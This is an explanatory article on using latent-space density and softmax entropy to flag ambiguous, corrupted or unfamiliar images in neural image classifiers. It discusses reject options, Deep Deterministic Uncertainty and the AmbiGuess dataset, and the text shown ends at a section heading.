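# Using latent-space density to flag ambiguous or low-quality images

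## Latent density, image quality and ambiguity: the basics

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or a thousand kinds of object. Most classifiers today are neural networks. A standard one returns a class for any picture, even if no expert could classify it or it shows something that isn't on the list. Researchers have therefore looked for signs that an answer is unreliable.

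When a neural network classifies a picture, it turns the picture into a list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a latent space. The training pictures have their own points in the same space. Latent density is an estimate of how concentrated the training pictures are around a given point, and a density flag is a warning issued when the estimate for a new picture falls below a chosen threshold. People read such a flag as a sign that the picture is unusual, is of poor quality, or could belong to more than one class, but a picture can have any one of these problems without the others.

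### From pixels to probabilities

Take a single photograph and follow it through Inception-ResNet-v2, the network that Ramalho and Miranda (2019), in *Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty*, used for their experiments. The network applies a long series of nonlinear maps to the pixel values, layer after layer. The last of these layers outputs the feature vector z, which for this network has 1,536 entries. A linear map then converts z into one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores s₁, s₂, … into positive numbers that add up to one:

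p(y = i | z) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Softmax confidence is the largest of the class probabilities. Softmax entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely.

A well-trained network must already separate the classes in z, because it computes the class scores from z with only a linear map. Ramalho and Miranda therefore expected images of the same class to cluster roughly together in latent space, and they preferred to estimate density there because raw pixels have far too many dimensions. Their index of feature vectors covered all 1.2 million training images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and took up 5 gigabytes.

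Two quantities are now available at the point z. The density p(z) answers the question "how common are images like this one?" The class posterior p(y | z) answers "of the images that land at this point, what share belongs to each class?" Bayes' rule connects them:

p(z) = Σ p(z | y) p(y), summed over the classes y

p(y | z) = p(z | y) p(y) / p(z)

Here p(z | y) is the class-conditional density, the density of images of one class only, and p(y) is how common that class is. If images of every class became ten times rarer around z, the density would fall tenfold, but the posterior would stay the same because the division in the second line cancels the common factor. Unlike the posterior, density also depends on the coordinates used to measure it. The softmax output estimates the posterior, so it carries no direct information about p(z).

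### Three density estimators

A kernel density estimate puts a small bump on every training point and averages the bumps:

p̂(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ K((z − zᵢ)/h) / hᵈ

where n is the number of training points, d the number of dimensions, K the shape of the bump (often a Gaussian) and h its width. A very small h gives a spike at each training image and almost nothing elsewhere, while a large h smears the classes into one another and fills any gap between them. Summing over a million points for each new image is slow, so Ramalho and Miranda summed only over the nearest neighbours. They also allowed a plain distance in place of the bump, in which case the score goes up as the density goes down.

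The second estimator fits one Gaussian to each class. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, did this by computing the mean μ and the covariance matrix S of each class's feature vectors, which takes one pass through the training set. The class-conditional density is then

p̂(z | y) = det(2πS)^(−1/2) · exp(−D²/2), with D² = (z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ)

and the overall density is the sum over classes, weighted by how common each class is. D is the Mahalanobis distance: the distance from the class mean, scaled by how much the features vary in each direction. If all classes share one covariance matrix, the factor in front of the exponential is the same for each, and ranking images by class-conditional density is the same as ranking them by Mahalanobis distance. With a separate matrix per class the two rankings can differ, because a tight class has a taller peak than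 a diffuse one. The method also assumes that each class is a single elliptical cloud, which is a lot to ask of a class such as "dog".

The k-nearest-neighbour estimate makes no such assumption. It grows a ball around z until the ball contains k training points, and reads the density off the size of the ball:

p̂(z) = k / (n · V · rᵈ)

where r is the distance to the k-th nearest training point and V is the volume of a ball of radius one in d dimensions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, apply the formula to each class separately and set k to a fixed fraction of the class's size, so that estimates for common and rare classes are comparable. The exponent d makes the absolute values almost meaningless in a large latent space. With 1,536 dimensions, a 1% increase in r lowers the estimated density by a factor of more than four million. The order of the images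 is the same whether one sorts by r or by p̂, however, and one can simply put the threshold on the distance.

### Atypical, low-quality, ambiguous, out-of-distribution

An atypical image has few similar examples in the training data, whether or not its class is clear. A low-quality image has a fault such as blur, noise, poor lighting or compression. An ambiguous image has more than one plausible class label, even to an expert. An out-of-distribution (OOD) image comes from a different source than the training data, for instance a class the classifier has no label for.

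Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, give a medical example that separates most of these. A system looks for a certain cancer in ultrasound images. One patient has an implant, which hardly ever occurs in the training set: the image is atypical, but a doctor can label it, and the newly labelled image is useful for further training. Another patient's scan looks like thousands of others and does not contain enough information to settle the diagnosis. That one is ambiguous, and an honest probability is the best output anyone could give. Then somebody feeds in a picture that is not an ultrasound image at all, and the system should refuse to answer. A low-quality case is easy to add: a scan full of noise in which the tumour is nevertheless obvious. (Weiss and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" more broadly, for anything that the training set covers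 too thinly, so they count the implant and many corrupted images under it.)

The categories can overlap. A handwritten 3 is still legible with mild blur, but enough blur closes the gaps that distinguish it from an 8, so a low-quality image can gradually become ambiguous. Blurred photographs are not atypical if the training set is full of them. Ambiguous images can also be common, since many people write a 4 that could pass for a 9. OOD images should be atypical, but a network may map them to the same latent region as familiar images, a failure known as feature collapse.

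Weiss and colleagues also define ambiguity formally: an image is truly ambiguous if and only if more than one class has a probability above zero given the image. Taken literally, this is a very low bar, but it makes ambiguity a property of the classification problem rather than of any particular model. A small exercise they did with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, shows how much this matters. They took the 300 of its 10,000 test images with the highest softmax entropy and, checking by hand, found only 18 that looked potentially ambiguous. Some of the other 282 were invalid images, and others were ordinary digits that the classifier handled badly. They acknowledge that the selection was subjective, but another reviewer would be unlikely to find as many as 200. High softmax entropy is therefore also an imperfect sign of ambiguity.

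The literature often describes these distinctions as two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, and more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data, so more data can reduce it. Mukhoti and colleagues' test for the difference is to add the image to the training set, retrain, and see whether the uncertainty at that point falls. Latent density meets this test as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty because a new training point raises the density around itself. But adding a scan that is compatible with two diagnoses does not resolve its ambiguity. Ramalho and Miranda, however, use "epistemic" for the uncertainty from unknown classes and shifted data, and write that a larger training set cannot reduce it, presumably because they mean more data of the same kind.

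### Two bell curves

Low density could reveal ambiguity if the classes form separate clusters in latent space. An image that is half one class and half another should then land between the clusters, where there are few training images. Mukhoti and colleagues describe this effect in DUQ, an earlier method that scores an image by its distance to the nearest class centre. An ambiguous image lies between two centres and appears far from both, so it gets much the same score as an image that resembles nothing in the training set.

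A one-dimensional example shows when the argument works. Let there be two equally common classes, and let the features of each follow a Gaussian with unit variance, one centred at −m and the other at +m. Write φ for the standard Gaussian density. Then

p(z) = ½ φ(z + m) + ½ φ(z − m)

p(+ | z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2mz))

The point z = 0 is fully ambiguous for every m, since both classes have a posterior of one half there.

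| m | Point | Density | Posterior of the + class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (midpoint) | 0.054 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 (class centre) | 0.200 | 0.9997 |
| 2 | 4 (far side) | 0.027 | 0.9999999 |
| 0.5 | 0 (midpoint) | 0.352 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 (class centre) | 0.320 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 4 (far side) | 0.0004 | 0.98 |

With m = 2, the midpoint has about a quarter of the density of a class centre, which fits the geometric argument. But the point 4, whose class is almost certain, has only half the density of the midpoint. Any threshold that flags the midpoint therefore also flags everything beyond ±3.62. A threshold of 0.06, for example, flags about 9% of all images. A third of these lie in the gap between the classes, where the top class has a posterior below 0.75, and the rest lie in the outer tails, where it is above 0.999999.

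Using the class-conditional density instead is slightly worse. The points 0 and 4 are both two units from the centre of the + class, so they have the same density under that class. The midpoint, 0, has twice the overall density of 4 only because both classes contribute to it.

With m = 0.5, the flag is worse than random at finding ambiguous images. The classes overlap so much that their combined density has a single peak, at the fully ambiguous point. Any threshold high enough to flag an image at that point would also flag every other image.

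The midpoint changes from a peak to a dip at m = 1, because the second derivative of p at zero equals φ(m)(m² − 1), which is negative for m below 1 and positive above it. *Analysis of the maximal posterior partition in the Dirichlet Process Gaussian Mixture* (2016) contains a short proof that there are exactly two peaks when m exceeds 1. In *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures*, Améndola, Engström and Haase (2017) recount the older general result that a mixture with equal weights and variances has one peak if and only if the means are at most two standard deviations apart. Ray and Lindsay (2005), in *The Topography of Multivariate Normal Mixtures*, extended the analysis to any number of dimensions. When the classes share a covariance matrix, two peaks require a squared Mahalanobis distance between the means of more than 4, which is the same condition.

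Two classes with separate means may have no low-density gap between them if they differ in shape. Améndola and colleagues give an example in the plane with means at (1, 0) and (0, 1), where each class is stretched along a different axis so that the two clouds cross near the origin. The mixture has a third peak there. At the origin, both classes are equally likely and the density is 0.31, compared with 0.25 at either class mean, so a fully ambiguous image would have a higher density than a typical example of its class.

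Density alone therefore cannot identify ambiguity, because a point with low or high density can have any posterior. The posterior alone cannot show that a point is far from the data. In the example with m = 2, it moves closer to certainty as z moves away from the data, and at z = 40, where no training image will ever lie, the formula gives near-perfect confidence. Li and colleagues illustrate both problems with a toy data set of two interlocking crescents. A score based on competition between classes missed errors far from the training data, and a score based on low density missed errors near the boundary between the crescents. Li and colleagues compute the two scores separately from the same class-conditional densities. Ambiguity is the posterior of the runner-up class divided by that of the predicted class, and atypicality is one over the density of the predicted class.

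### Ambiguity reject and distance reject

Statisticians and engineers had separated the two problems long before neural networks became the standard tool for image classification. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow of IBM studied a recognition system that can decline to answer. It rejects an input when the highest posterior probability is below 1 − t, for a chosen threshold t. *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers* (Dalitz, 2009) explains that this rule is optimal because no other rule rejects fewer inputs at the same error rate. The best t is the loss from a rejection divided by the loss from an error, so if sending a scan to a doctor is a tenth as bad as a wrong diagnosis, the system should send every scan it classifies with less than 90% confidence. The rule is optimal for the true posteriors but may not be for estimated ones.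 *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea back to a 1957 paper by Chow and still treats his rule as the optimal rejector.

Chow assumed that all classes are known. In 1993, Dubuisson and Masson dropped this assumption, renamed Chow's rule the "ambiguity reject" and added a "distance reject" for inputs so far from the training data that they probably belong to no known class. A density flag is a distance reject in latent space. According to *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules* (Le Capitaine and Frélicot, 2012), Dubuisson and Masson were the first to implement the distance reject with a threshold on the mixture density, p(z).

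Dubuisson later applied both rules to car parts. *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition* (Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier, 1999) used sensor readings from a fresh catalytic converter and from one that had aged to the legal emission limit. It had no readings from converters in between, because ageing a converter on a test bench is expensive. A half-aged converter is still good, since it has not reached the limit, but its readings fall between the two clusters. Dubuisson and colleagues wanted the system to distance-reject it as unknown rather than force it into a class, although by the geometric argument its readings should be ambiguous. The gap between two clusters can thus contain cases that are merely missing from the training data.

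Their thresholds were a reject cost of 0.3 and a density of 0.02. If we apply these to the two bell curves with m = 2, the ambiguity reject covers points within 0.21 of the midpoint and the distance reject covers points beyond ±4.14, so the two regions do not overlap. With m = 0.5, the ambiguity reject covers the densest 55% of the images.

Dalitz tried the distance reject on scanned pages, where low density is naturally read as a sign of poor image quality. The 22 pages came from two printed books of Byzantine chant, from 1825 and 1847, and had many broken and touching symbols and a lot of dirt. He rejected a symbol when its mean distance to its nearest neighbours in a clean training set was too large. This caught broken, touching and unknown symbols well, even at a low rate of false alarms. It did much less well on noise, because specks of dirt often look like dots or commas, which are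 legitimate symbols in these books, and so fall in dense regions.

Current terminology keeps both rejects, though the distinction between them has changed slightly. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls them ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. Ambiguity rejection covers regions where the classes overlap, perhaps because the features omit something important, and also regions where the model is too simple to draw the right boundary. More data of the same kind helps with neither, but in the second case the images may be perfectly clear to a person. The paper adds that a filter separate from the classifier typically serves only for novelty rejection, because its only input is the new example's similarity to the training set. A flag on overall density is a filter of this kind.

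### AUROC

Comparing a density flag with softmax confidence requires a measure that does not depend on the choice of threshold. The usual one is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of bad images that are flagged against the share of good images flagged by mistake, as the threshold moves through its whole range. The area under it equals the chance that the score ranks a random bad image above a random good one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and below 0.5 the ranking is reversed.

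In the bell-curve example, if the bad images are fully ambiguous ones at z = 0 and the good ones are random draws from the mixture, low density has an AUROC of 0.95 when m = 2 and 0 when m = 0.5. The entropy of the true posterior has an AUROC of 1 in both cases. The 0.95 should be read with some caution, because AUROC doesn't account for how rare the bad images are and a high value can come with many false alarms. In the m = 2 set-up, two thirds of the images flagged at a threshold of 0.06 had no ambiguity.

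How well density works also depends heavily on what counts as "bad". Ramalho and Miranda scored the same ImageNet classifier on two tasks. For finding misclassified images in the standard validation set, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.844, against 0.772 for a nearest-neighbour density score and 0.786 for the Mahalanobis distance. For finding photographs of classes the network had not been trained on, the figures were 0.818, 0.816 and 0.835, in the same order. The network is old and the gaps are modest, but density clearly did better, relative to confidence, on the second task, which resembles a distance reject. They suggest that density did worse on the first task because misclassified images may still lie close to the training data, in places where the network cannot separate the classes. The two bell curves with m = 0.5 are an example of this.

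## Ambiguous digits and Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Ramalho and Miranda compared density and softmax confidence as alternative scores for the same task. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), a method from Mukhoti and colleagues, uses latent density to decide whether an image is familiar, and softmax entropy to decide whether a familiar image is ambiguous. They released the work in 2021 and published a revised version in 2023 at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. They needed many ambiguous images to test the method, and ordinary MNIST has very few, so they made their own data set.

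### Making ambiguous digits

The new digits come from a variational autoencoder trained on MNIST. Its encoder network compresses a digit into a short code, and its decoder network turns a code back into a picture. These codes form a latent space separate from the classifier's, where DDU later measures density. Mukhoti and colleagues encoded two digits of different classes, mixed their codes and decoded the mixture. Mixing a 4 and a 9 this way can produce a single digit with a half-closed top. Mixing the pixels directly would give two faint, overlapping digits.

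Many mixtures are scribbles, and others are perfectly good 4s or 9s. To sort them, the researchers used an ensemble, meaning several classifiers trained separately on ordinary MNIST. The entropy of the ensemble's average prediction splits into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = disagreement between the networks + average entropy of the single networks

The disagreement term, a mutual information, is high when the networks give confident but different answers. Mixtures with high disagreement were discarded as junk. Each remaining mixture got several labels drawn at random from the ensemble's class probabilities, so a digit with a 60% chance of being a 4 was labeled 4 about 60% of the time.

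According to the paper, Ambiguous-MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Dirty-MNIST combines it with ordinary MNIST in equal numbers, for 120,000 training and 20,000 test images. The notebook that Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues published to generate the data differs in some details. It mixes two to four digits rather than two. It selects 6,000 distinct images for training and another 6,000 for testing from more than four million candidates, and gives each image ten labels.

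The notebook also sets a low threshold for ambiguity. It accepts any image with an entropy of at least 0.05 nats (measured with natural logarithms), while an even split between two classes has an entropy of 0.69. Of the 6,024 images shortlisted for testing, 53% had an entropy below 0.44, so the ensemble gave their top class a probability of at least 84%. For 17% of the shortlisted images, that probability was at least 96%. Weiss and colleagues have criticised the data set and generated ambiguous digits of their own.

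### How DDU works

1. Build a classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so that the block computes x + g(x) instead of g(x). Spectral normalisation scales down a layer's weights if the layer could stretch the distance between two inputs by more than a set factor.
2. Train the classifier in the ordinary way, with the usual cross-entropy loss.
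3. Fit one Gaussian per class to the training images' feature vectors, each with its own covariance matrix. This step needs no retraining and no examples of OOD images.
4. For a new image, compare the overall density with a threshold. The training images alone are enough to set the threshold, for instance at a density that 99% of them exceed.
5. If the density is high enough, read the softmax entropy.

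The result is a three-way decision:

| Latent density | Softmax entropy | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Ignored | Unfamiliar image, no reliable class probabilities |
| High | High | Ambiguous image |
| High | Low | Clear image |

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty applies Dubuisson and Masson's distance reject, then an ambiguity reject, in latent space. It checks density first because a single network's softmax entropy can take almost any value on an unfamiliar image. For example, a large ensemble's average prediction could be an even split between 4 and 9 for two different images. One is an ambiguous digit, and every network gives each class 50%. The other is an unfamiliar image that half the networks confidently call a 4 and the other half a 9. A single network from this ensemble would have an entropy of 0.69 on the ambiguous digit but close to zero on the unfamiliar image.

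Mukhoti and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two images have the same entropy under the ensemble's average prediction, but the networks disagree more about one of them, then some of the networks must give that image the lower softmax entropy. This follows from the equation above, because with the total fixed, more disagreement leaves less average entropy for the individual networks. The effect also appeared in practice when Mukhoti and colleagues trained 30 networks on the same photographs and tested them on pictures of house numbers. The distribution of softmax entropy varied considerably from one network to the next.

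### Digits, ambiguous digits and clothes

The main demonstration used a ResNet-18, a common residual network, trained on Dirty-MNIST, with Fashion-MNIST as the source of OOD images. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. Density separated these from the digits almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. Softmax entropy reached only 0.830 because many pictures of clothes had the same entropy as ambiguous digits.

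The densities of clear and ambiguous digits overlap, and Mukhoti and colleagues state that density confounds the two. Softmax entropy picked out the most ambiguous digits instead. They show the overlap in a histogram but report no AUROC for clear against ambiguous digits, so it is hard to say whether density carries a little information about ambiguity or none.

The experiment's design makes an overlap very likely. Half the training images come from Ambiguous-MNIST, so training points fill the space between the 4s and the 9s. Its labels are random, so the same image can be labeled 4 in one copy and 9 in another, which stretches both Gaussians into the gap. The junk filter had also removed the mixtures that the ensemble scored as least similar to MNIST. The experiment therefore shows that density does not reveal ambiguity when the training set contains many ambiguous images. A classifier trained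 only on clear digits may still have an empty gap where an ambiguous digit would land.

DUQ (Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification), the nearest-centre method that van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced in 2020, has trouble with ambiguous images that fall between two class centres. It scores an image by its distance d from the nearest centre. Suppose that two centres are four units apart and the score is exp(−d²/2). An image halfway between them scores 0.135, but so does an image two units out on the far side of either centre, and DUQ has no second score to distinguish them.

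DDU has the same geometric problem as DUQ, because its Gaussian density also falls off between the class centres. If an ambiguous image lands in an empty gap between them, DDU classifies it as unfamiliar without using the entropy. DDU's advantage over DUQ is that it also measures entropy, which becomes useful once the training set includes enough ambiguous images to fill the gap.

### Feature collapse

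The same experiment went much worse with two networks that have no residual connections. Density separated clothes from digits with an AUROC of 0.714 using LeNet, a small early network for reading digits, and 0.890 using VGG-16, a much deeper one. With LeNet, density did worse than softmax entropy, which scored 0.842.

Mukhoti and colleagues blame feature collapse. A digit classifier is trained only to distinguish the ten digits from each other, so it may discard the features that distinguish a sandal from a 5. If a sandal and a 5 map to the same latent point, they have the same density, and a better density estimator cannot separate them. If the densities of familiar and unfamiliar images do not overlap at all, this rules out collapse between them. An overlap is weaker evidence of collapse, since it can have other causes.

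To prevent collapse, the network f should roughly preserve distances. The formal requirement is the bi-Lipschitz condition, which for any two images x₁ and x₂ reads

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂)

with positive constants K_L and K_U. The left-hand inequality, called sensitivity, keeps different images apart in latent space. The right-hand one, called smoothness, stops a tiny change in the picture from moving its latent point a long way.

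Spectral normalisation limits stretching, so on its own it provides only smoothness. Sensitivity comes from combining it with residual connections. If g stretches distances by at most a factor c, then by the triangle inequality x + g(x) multiplies any distance by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. With c below 1, two different inputs can never map to the same output. For Dirty-MNIST, however, the researchers used cross-validation to choose a limit of 3 per layer, which is too loose for this guarantee.

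The condition can't hold for all possible images. A 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and the main network in the paper's photograph experiments reduces these to 640 features. Any continuous map into fewer dimensions sends some pairs of different inputs to the same point. Spectral normalisation and residual connections can make collapse less likely for the images that matter, but experiments have to show whether they do.

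The paper's experiments suggest that residual connections contribute more than spectral normalisation to detecting OOD images. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and lorries, and tested with house numbers from the SVHN data set as OOD images. For Wide-ResNet-28-10, a residual network, density had an AUROC of 0.961 without spectral normalisation and 0.979 with it. For VGG-16, which has no residual connections, the figures were 0.893 and 0.896. On two other sets of OOD photographs, spectral normalisation improved the residual network's score by less than 0.005. VGG-16 is also a less accurate classifier, at 93.6% against 96.0%, so the missing connections may not explain the whole difference in AUROC between the two networks.

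### Why DDU keeps the softmax layer

The fitted Gaussians provide class probabilities as well as a density, through Bayes' rule. It would be simpler to take both from the Gaussians and ignore the softmax layer. Mukhoti and colleagues prove that this can fail, and call the problem an objective mismatch. Write q for the fitted model. Its log-likelihood for a feature vector z with label y splits into two terms:

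log q(y, z) = log q(y | z) + log q(z)

The first term rewards good class probabilities and the second rewards a good density. Computing each class's mean and covariance maximises their sum over the training data. At this maximum, the slopes of the two terms add to zero, but each slope may be nonzero. In that case, a small change to the Gaussians could improve either the class probabilities or the density, but would worsen the other. One model can be best at both if the classes form well-separated clusters, but ambiguous images and wrong labels reduce that separation.

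They illustrate this with three clusters of points in the plane, with 4% of the labels wrong. The scores below are average negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

| What the model was fitted to | Score for class probabilities | Score for density |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities only | 0.179 | 5.30 |
| Both together (one Gaussian per class) | 0.217 | 4.76 |
| Density only | – | 4.71 |

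The model fitted to both comes close to the best density but is overconfident about classes. Its predictions have almost no entropy even at a point whose label is uncertain. The same happened on CIFAR-10, where class probabilities from the Gaussians had a calibration error (the typical gap between confidence and accuracy) of 4.1%, compared with 2.2% for the softmax layer, although accuracy was practically identical.

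The proof's conclusion that one mixture "might not" be best at both objectives is deliberately hedged, because a more flexible model, with a narrow bump on every training point, can fit both on the training data at once. The mismatch therefore mainly concerns rigid models, such as one Gaussian per class. Li and colleagues take ambiguity and atypicality from the same class-conditional densities, but use nearest neighbours instead.

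### Results on photographs

With Wide-ResNet-28-10, density beat softmax entropy on all five pairs of data sets that Mukhoti and colleagues tried. The table shows the AUROC for telling OOD images from familiar ones. Results for single networks are averages over 25 runs. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet contain small photographs in 100 and 200 classes, respectively.

| Training set | OOD images | Density (DDU) | Softmax entropy | Ensemble of five networks |
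|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.979 | 0.944 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.913 | 0.894 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.911 | 0.884 | 0.901 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.875 | 0.774 | 0.795 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.830 |

The ensemble column uses the entropy of the average prediction. DDU roughly matches the ensemble with about a fifth of the computation, since it needs only one network. Its advantage over softmax entropy varies with the architecture. With a ResNet-50, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.948 for density and 0.938 for entropy.

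The choice of covariance matrix affects the score more on CIFAR-100 than on SVHN. Giving all classes one shared matrix, as in the ordinary Mahalanobis method, raised the score from 0.979 to 0.984 with SVHN as the OOD set, but lowered it from 0.913 to 0.829 with CIFAR-100. SVHN is a fairly easy test because house numbers look very different from animals and vehicles, so a method can do well on it and still miss unfamiliar photographs that look more like the training images.

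ImageNet-O is much harder. It contains photographs of things outside ImageNet's thousand classes, selected because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence. In the January 2022 version of their paper, Mukhoti and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.594 for density and 0.507 for softmax entropy with a ResNet-50. In the CVPR version, they reported 0.713 and 0.514 for the same network, with the same classification accuracy, and did not explain the change. The AUROC for an ensemble of three networks also rose between the versions, from 0.512 to 0.603, which suggests that the evaluation changed rather than DDU. Softmax entropy is close to guessing in both versions, as expected given how the photographs were selected. Density is better, but even at 0.713 it misranks more than a quarter of the pairs.

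These benchmarks test only the first step of the decision, because nobody added ambiguous images to them. An experiment on Pascal VOC, where the network assigns a class to every pixel of a photograph, gives some idea of what each score detects. Entropy was high along the outlines of objects, where a pixel could belong to either side. In one photograph, the network misclassified a large patch, and density was low across the whole patch while entropy was high only at its edges. The researchers picked this single example, so it illustrates the idea but does not test it.

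### Choosing which digits to label

Active learning can test how well a method handles ambiguous images. The computer picks images from an unlabelled pool, a person labels them, and the classifier is retrained on the larger set. Ambiguous images are poor choices because one more uncertain label does little to improve the classifier.

Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 ordinary digits and added five at a time, choosing those with the highest uncertainty scores, until they had 300. With ordinary MNIST as the pool, DDU reached 90% test accuracy after 160 labels, and softmax entropy needed 245. They then used a pool of 60,000 ambiguous digits and 1,000 ordinary ones. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while softmax entropy peaked at 50%. DUQ and latent-space density from a VGG-16 also did much worse than DDU. Disagreement within an ensemble of three networks worked about as well as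 DDU but took three times the compute.

This supports the idea that selecting images by density wastes fewer labels on ambiguous ones than selecting by entropy does. The experiment is also the closest the paper comes to a classifier trained only on clear digits, because the first 20 images were all ordinary. But the accuracy curves do not show how many ambiguous digits each method selected for labelling. DDU probably selected many, because they made up 98% of the pool and its accuracy stayed well below the 90% it had reached with fewer labels from the clean pool.

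The density estimates must also have been crude at the start, because twenty images, or two per class on average, are far too few to estimate a covariance matrix over the 512 features of a ResNet-18. Small samples also affect a test of whether density rises with more training data, as it should if it measures epistemic uncertainty. When the training set grew from 1% to 10% of Dirty-MNIST, the average log density of the test images rose from about −270 trillion to −1,279, while softmax entropy stayed between 0.66 and 0.83. Density rose as expected, but 1% of the data is only about 120 images per class, which leaves many directions of the latent space with no measurable spread. This lack of spread, rather than the images being so unfamiliar, probably explains the enormous negative value.

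### Corrupted photographs

CIFAR-10-C contains low-quality images of familiar things: the CIFAR-10 test photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage, including blur, noise, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Mukhoti and colleagues measured how well each score distinguished these from the undamaged photographs, using four residual or densely connected networks. At each severity, they averaged the AUROC over the kinds of damage, and the averages ranged from roughly 0.6 to 0.9. DDU did better than the other single-network methods, and often about as well as an ensemble.

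The averages hide large differences between kinds of damage. With Wide-ResNet-28-10, no method scored much above 0.66 on brightness changes, even at the highest severity, while every method scored above 0.8 on the mildest glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels. Brightness varies a lot among ordinary photographs, so a brighter picture of a horse may not be atypical. DDU later did poorly on ImageNet-C, the equivalent collection of damaged ImageNet photographs.

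Yoon and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, built DDU's density estimate into the prediction itself. They rescale the log density to lie between 0 and 1 and multiply the class scores by it, so an image with very low density gets equal probabilities for all classes. They tested how well this detects damaged images on CIFAR-10-C, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing scores 0.5 if there are as many clean images as damaged ones. Their method scored 0.579 at the mildest severity and 0.777 at the highest, compared with 0.564 and 0.750 for ordinary softmax confidence. The density therefore added only 0.015 to 0.027, and light damage remained nearly undetectable. Folding density into the class probabilities also means that an unfamiliar image and an ambiguous one can look alike again when judged by those probabilities alone.

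## Sixteen detectors tested on ambiguous, corrupted and invalid images

Mukhoti and colleagues did not settle how well density alone ranks ambiguous digits against clear ones. Weiss and colleagues measured this in the study that defined true ambiguity, by testing 16 detectors on images with four kinds of problem. Three detectors score how unusual an image's features are compared with those of the training images, and all three did worse than guessing on the ambiguous images.

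### Ambiguity and the decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary consists of the images at which its top two classes, say 4 and 9, have equal softmax probabilities. Weiss and colleagues reject defining ambiguity as closeness to this boundary, because the boundary depends on the particular model. Retraining the network moves the boundary without changing how hard a half-closed digit is to read.

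Suppose a poorly trained network's boundary between 4s and 9s runs through the clear 9s. The 9s nearest the boundary get a probability of about one half, although they are easy to read. The network misclassifies the clear 9s between the boundary and the truly ambiguous digits as 4s. More training images from that region would improve the network. A scribble that isn't a digit can also lie on the boundary.

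If researchers select test images because a classifier is uncertain about them, detectors based on the same kind of uncertainty have an unfair advantage. Weiss and colleagues make this criticism of Ambiguous-MNIST, whose creators filtered and sorted their mixtures by an ensemble's disagreement and entropy. They consider the dataset useful for its original purpose but circular as a general benchmark for detectors.

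### How AmbiGuess makes ambiguous images

Their own generator, AmbiGuess, does not use the classifier under test or any of the detectors. Like Mukhoti and colleagues, they decode points from an autoencoder's latent space, but they train separate autoencoders for each pair of classes so that no third class can lie between the two. In an autoencoder trained on all ten digits, the line from the 0s to the 7s can pass through the 4s, and a mixture of 0 and 7 then decodes to a clear 4.

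Each autoencoder has a discriminator, an extra network that learns to tell encoded images from random points drawn from a distribution the researchers chose. The encoder learns to produce encodings that the discriminator can't tell from those points, so the encoded images take on the chosen distribution. Weiss and colleagues chose two separate clusters in a plane. In their example, these are Gaussians with unit variance centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0). This leaves few training images around the midpoint (0, 0), where the density is about 2% of that at a cluster centre. The ambiguous images therefore come from the kind of gap that a density flag is meant to find, although this gap is in the autoencoder's latent space, not the classifier's.

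AmbiGuess then works as follows:

1. Divide the area between the clusters into a grid of cells.
2. Use the discriminator to score the centre of each cell for both classes, and rescale the two scores so that they add up to one. These are the class probabilities.
3. Drop the cells where the two probabilities are too far apart.
4. Sample points from the remaining cells, favouring those where a small step changes the decoded picture a lot. This makes the images more varied.
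5. Decode the points, give each image its own class probabilities as a label, and discard images that are not ambiguous enough.

For the test images, the two probabilities could differ by at most 0.25, so the more likely class never had more than 62.5%. For the training images, the limit was 0.4, or 70% for the more likely class. Weiss and colleagues trained 20 autoencoders for each of the 45 pairs of classes and discarded those that failed their quality checks. They used the rest to generate 20,000 training and 10,000 test images for each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They released the images and code with the journal version in 2023.

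One quality check required the discriminator to give the correct class the higher probability for more than 90% of ordinary images. But ordinary images lie in the two clusters, and the discriminator had few training examples from the gap between them. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that a label of 55% to 45% is accurate.

### Are the images really ambiguous?

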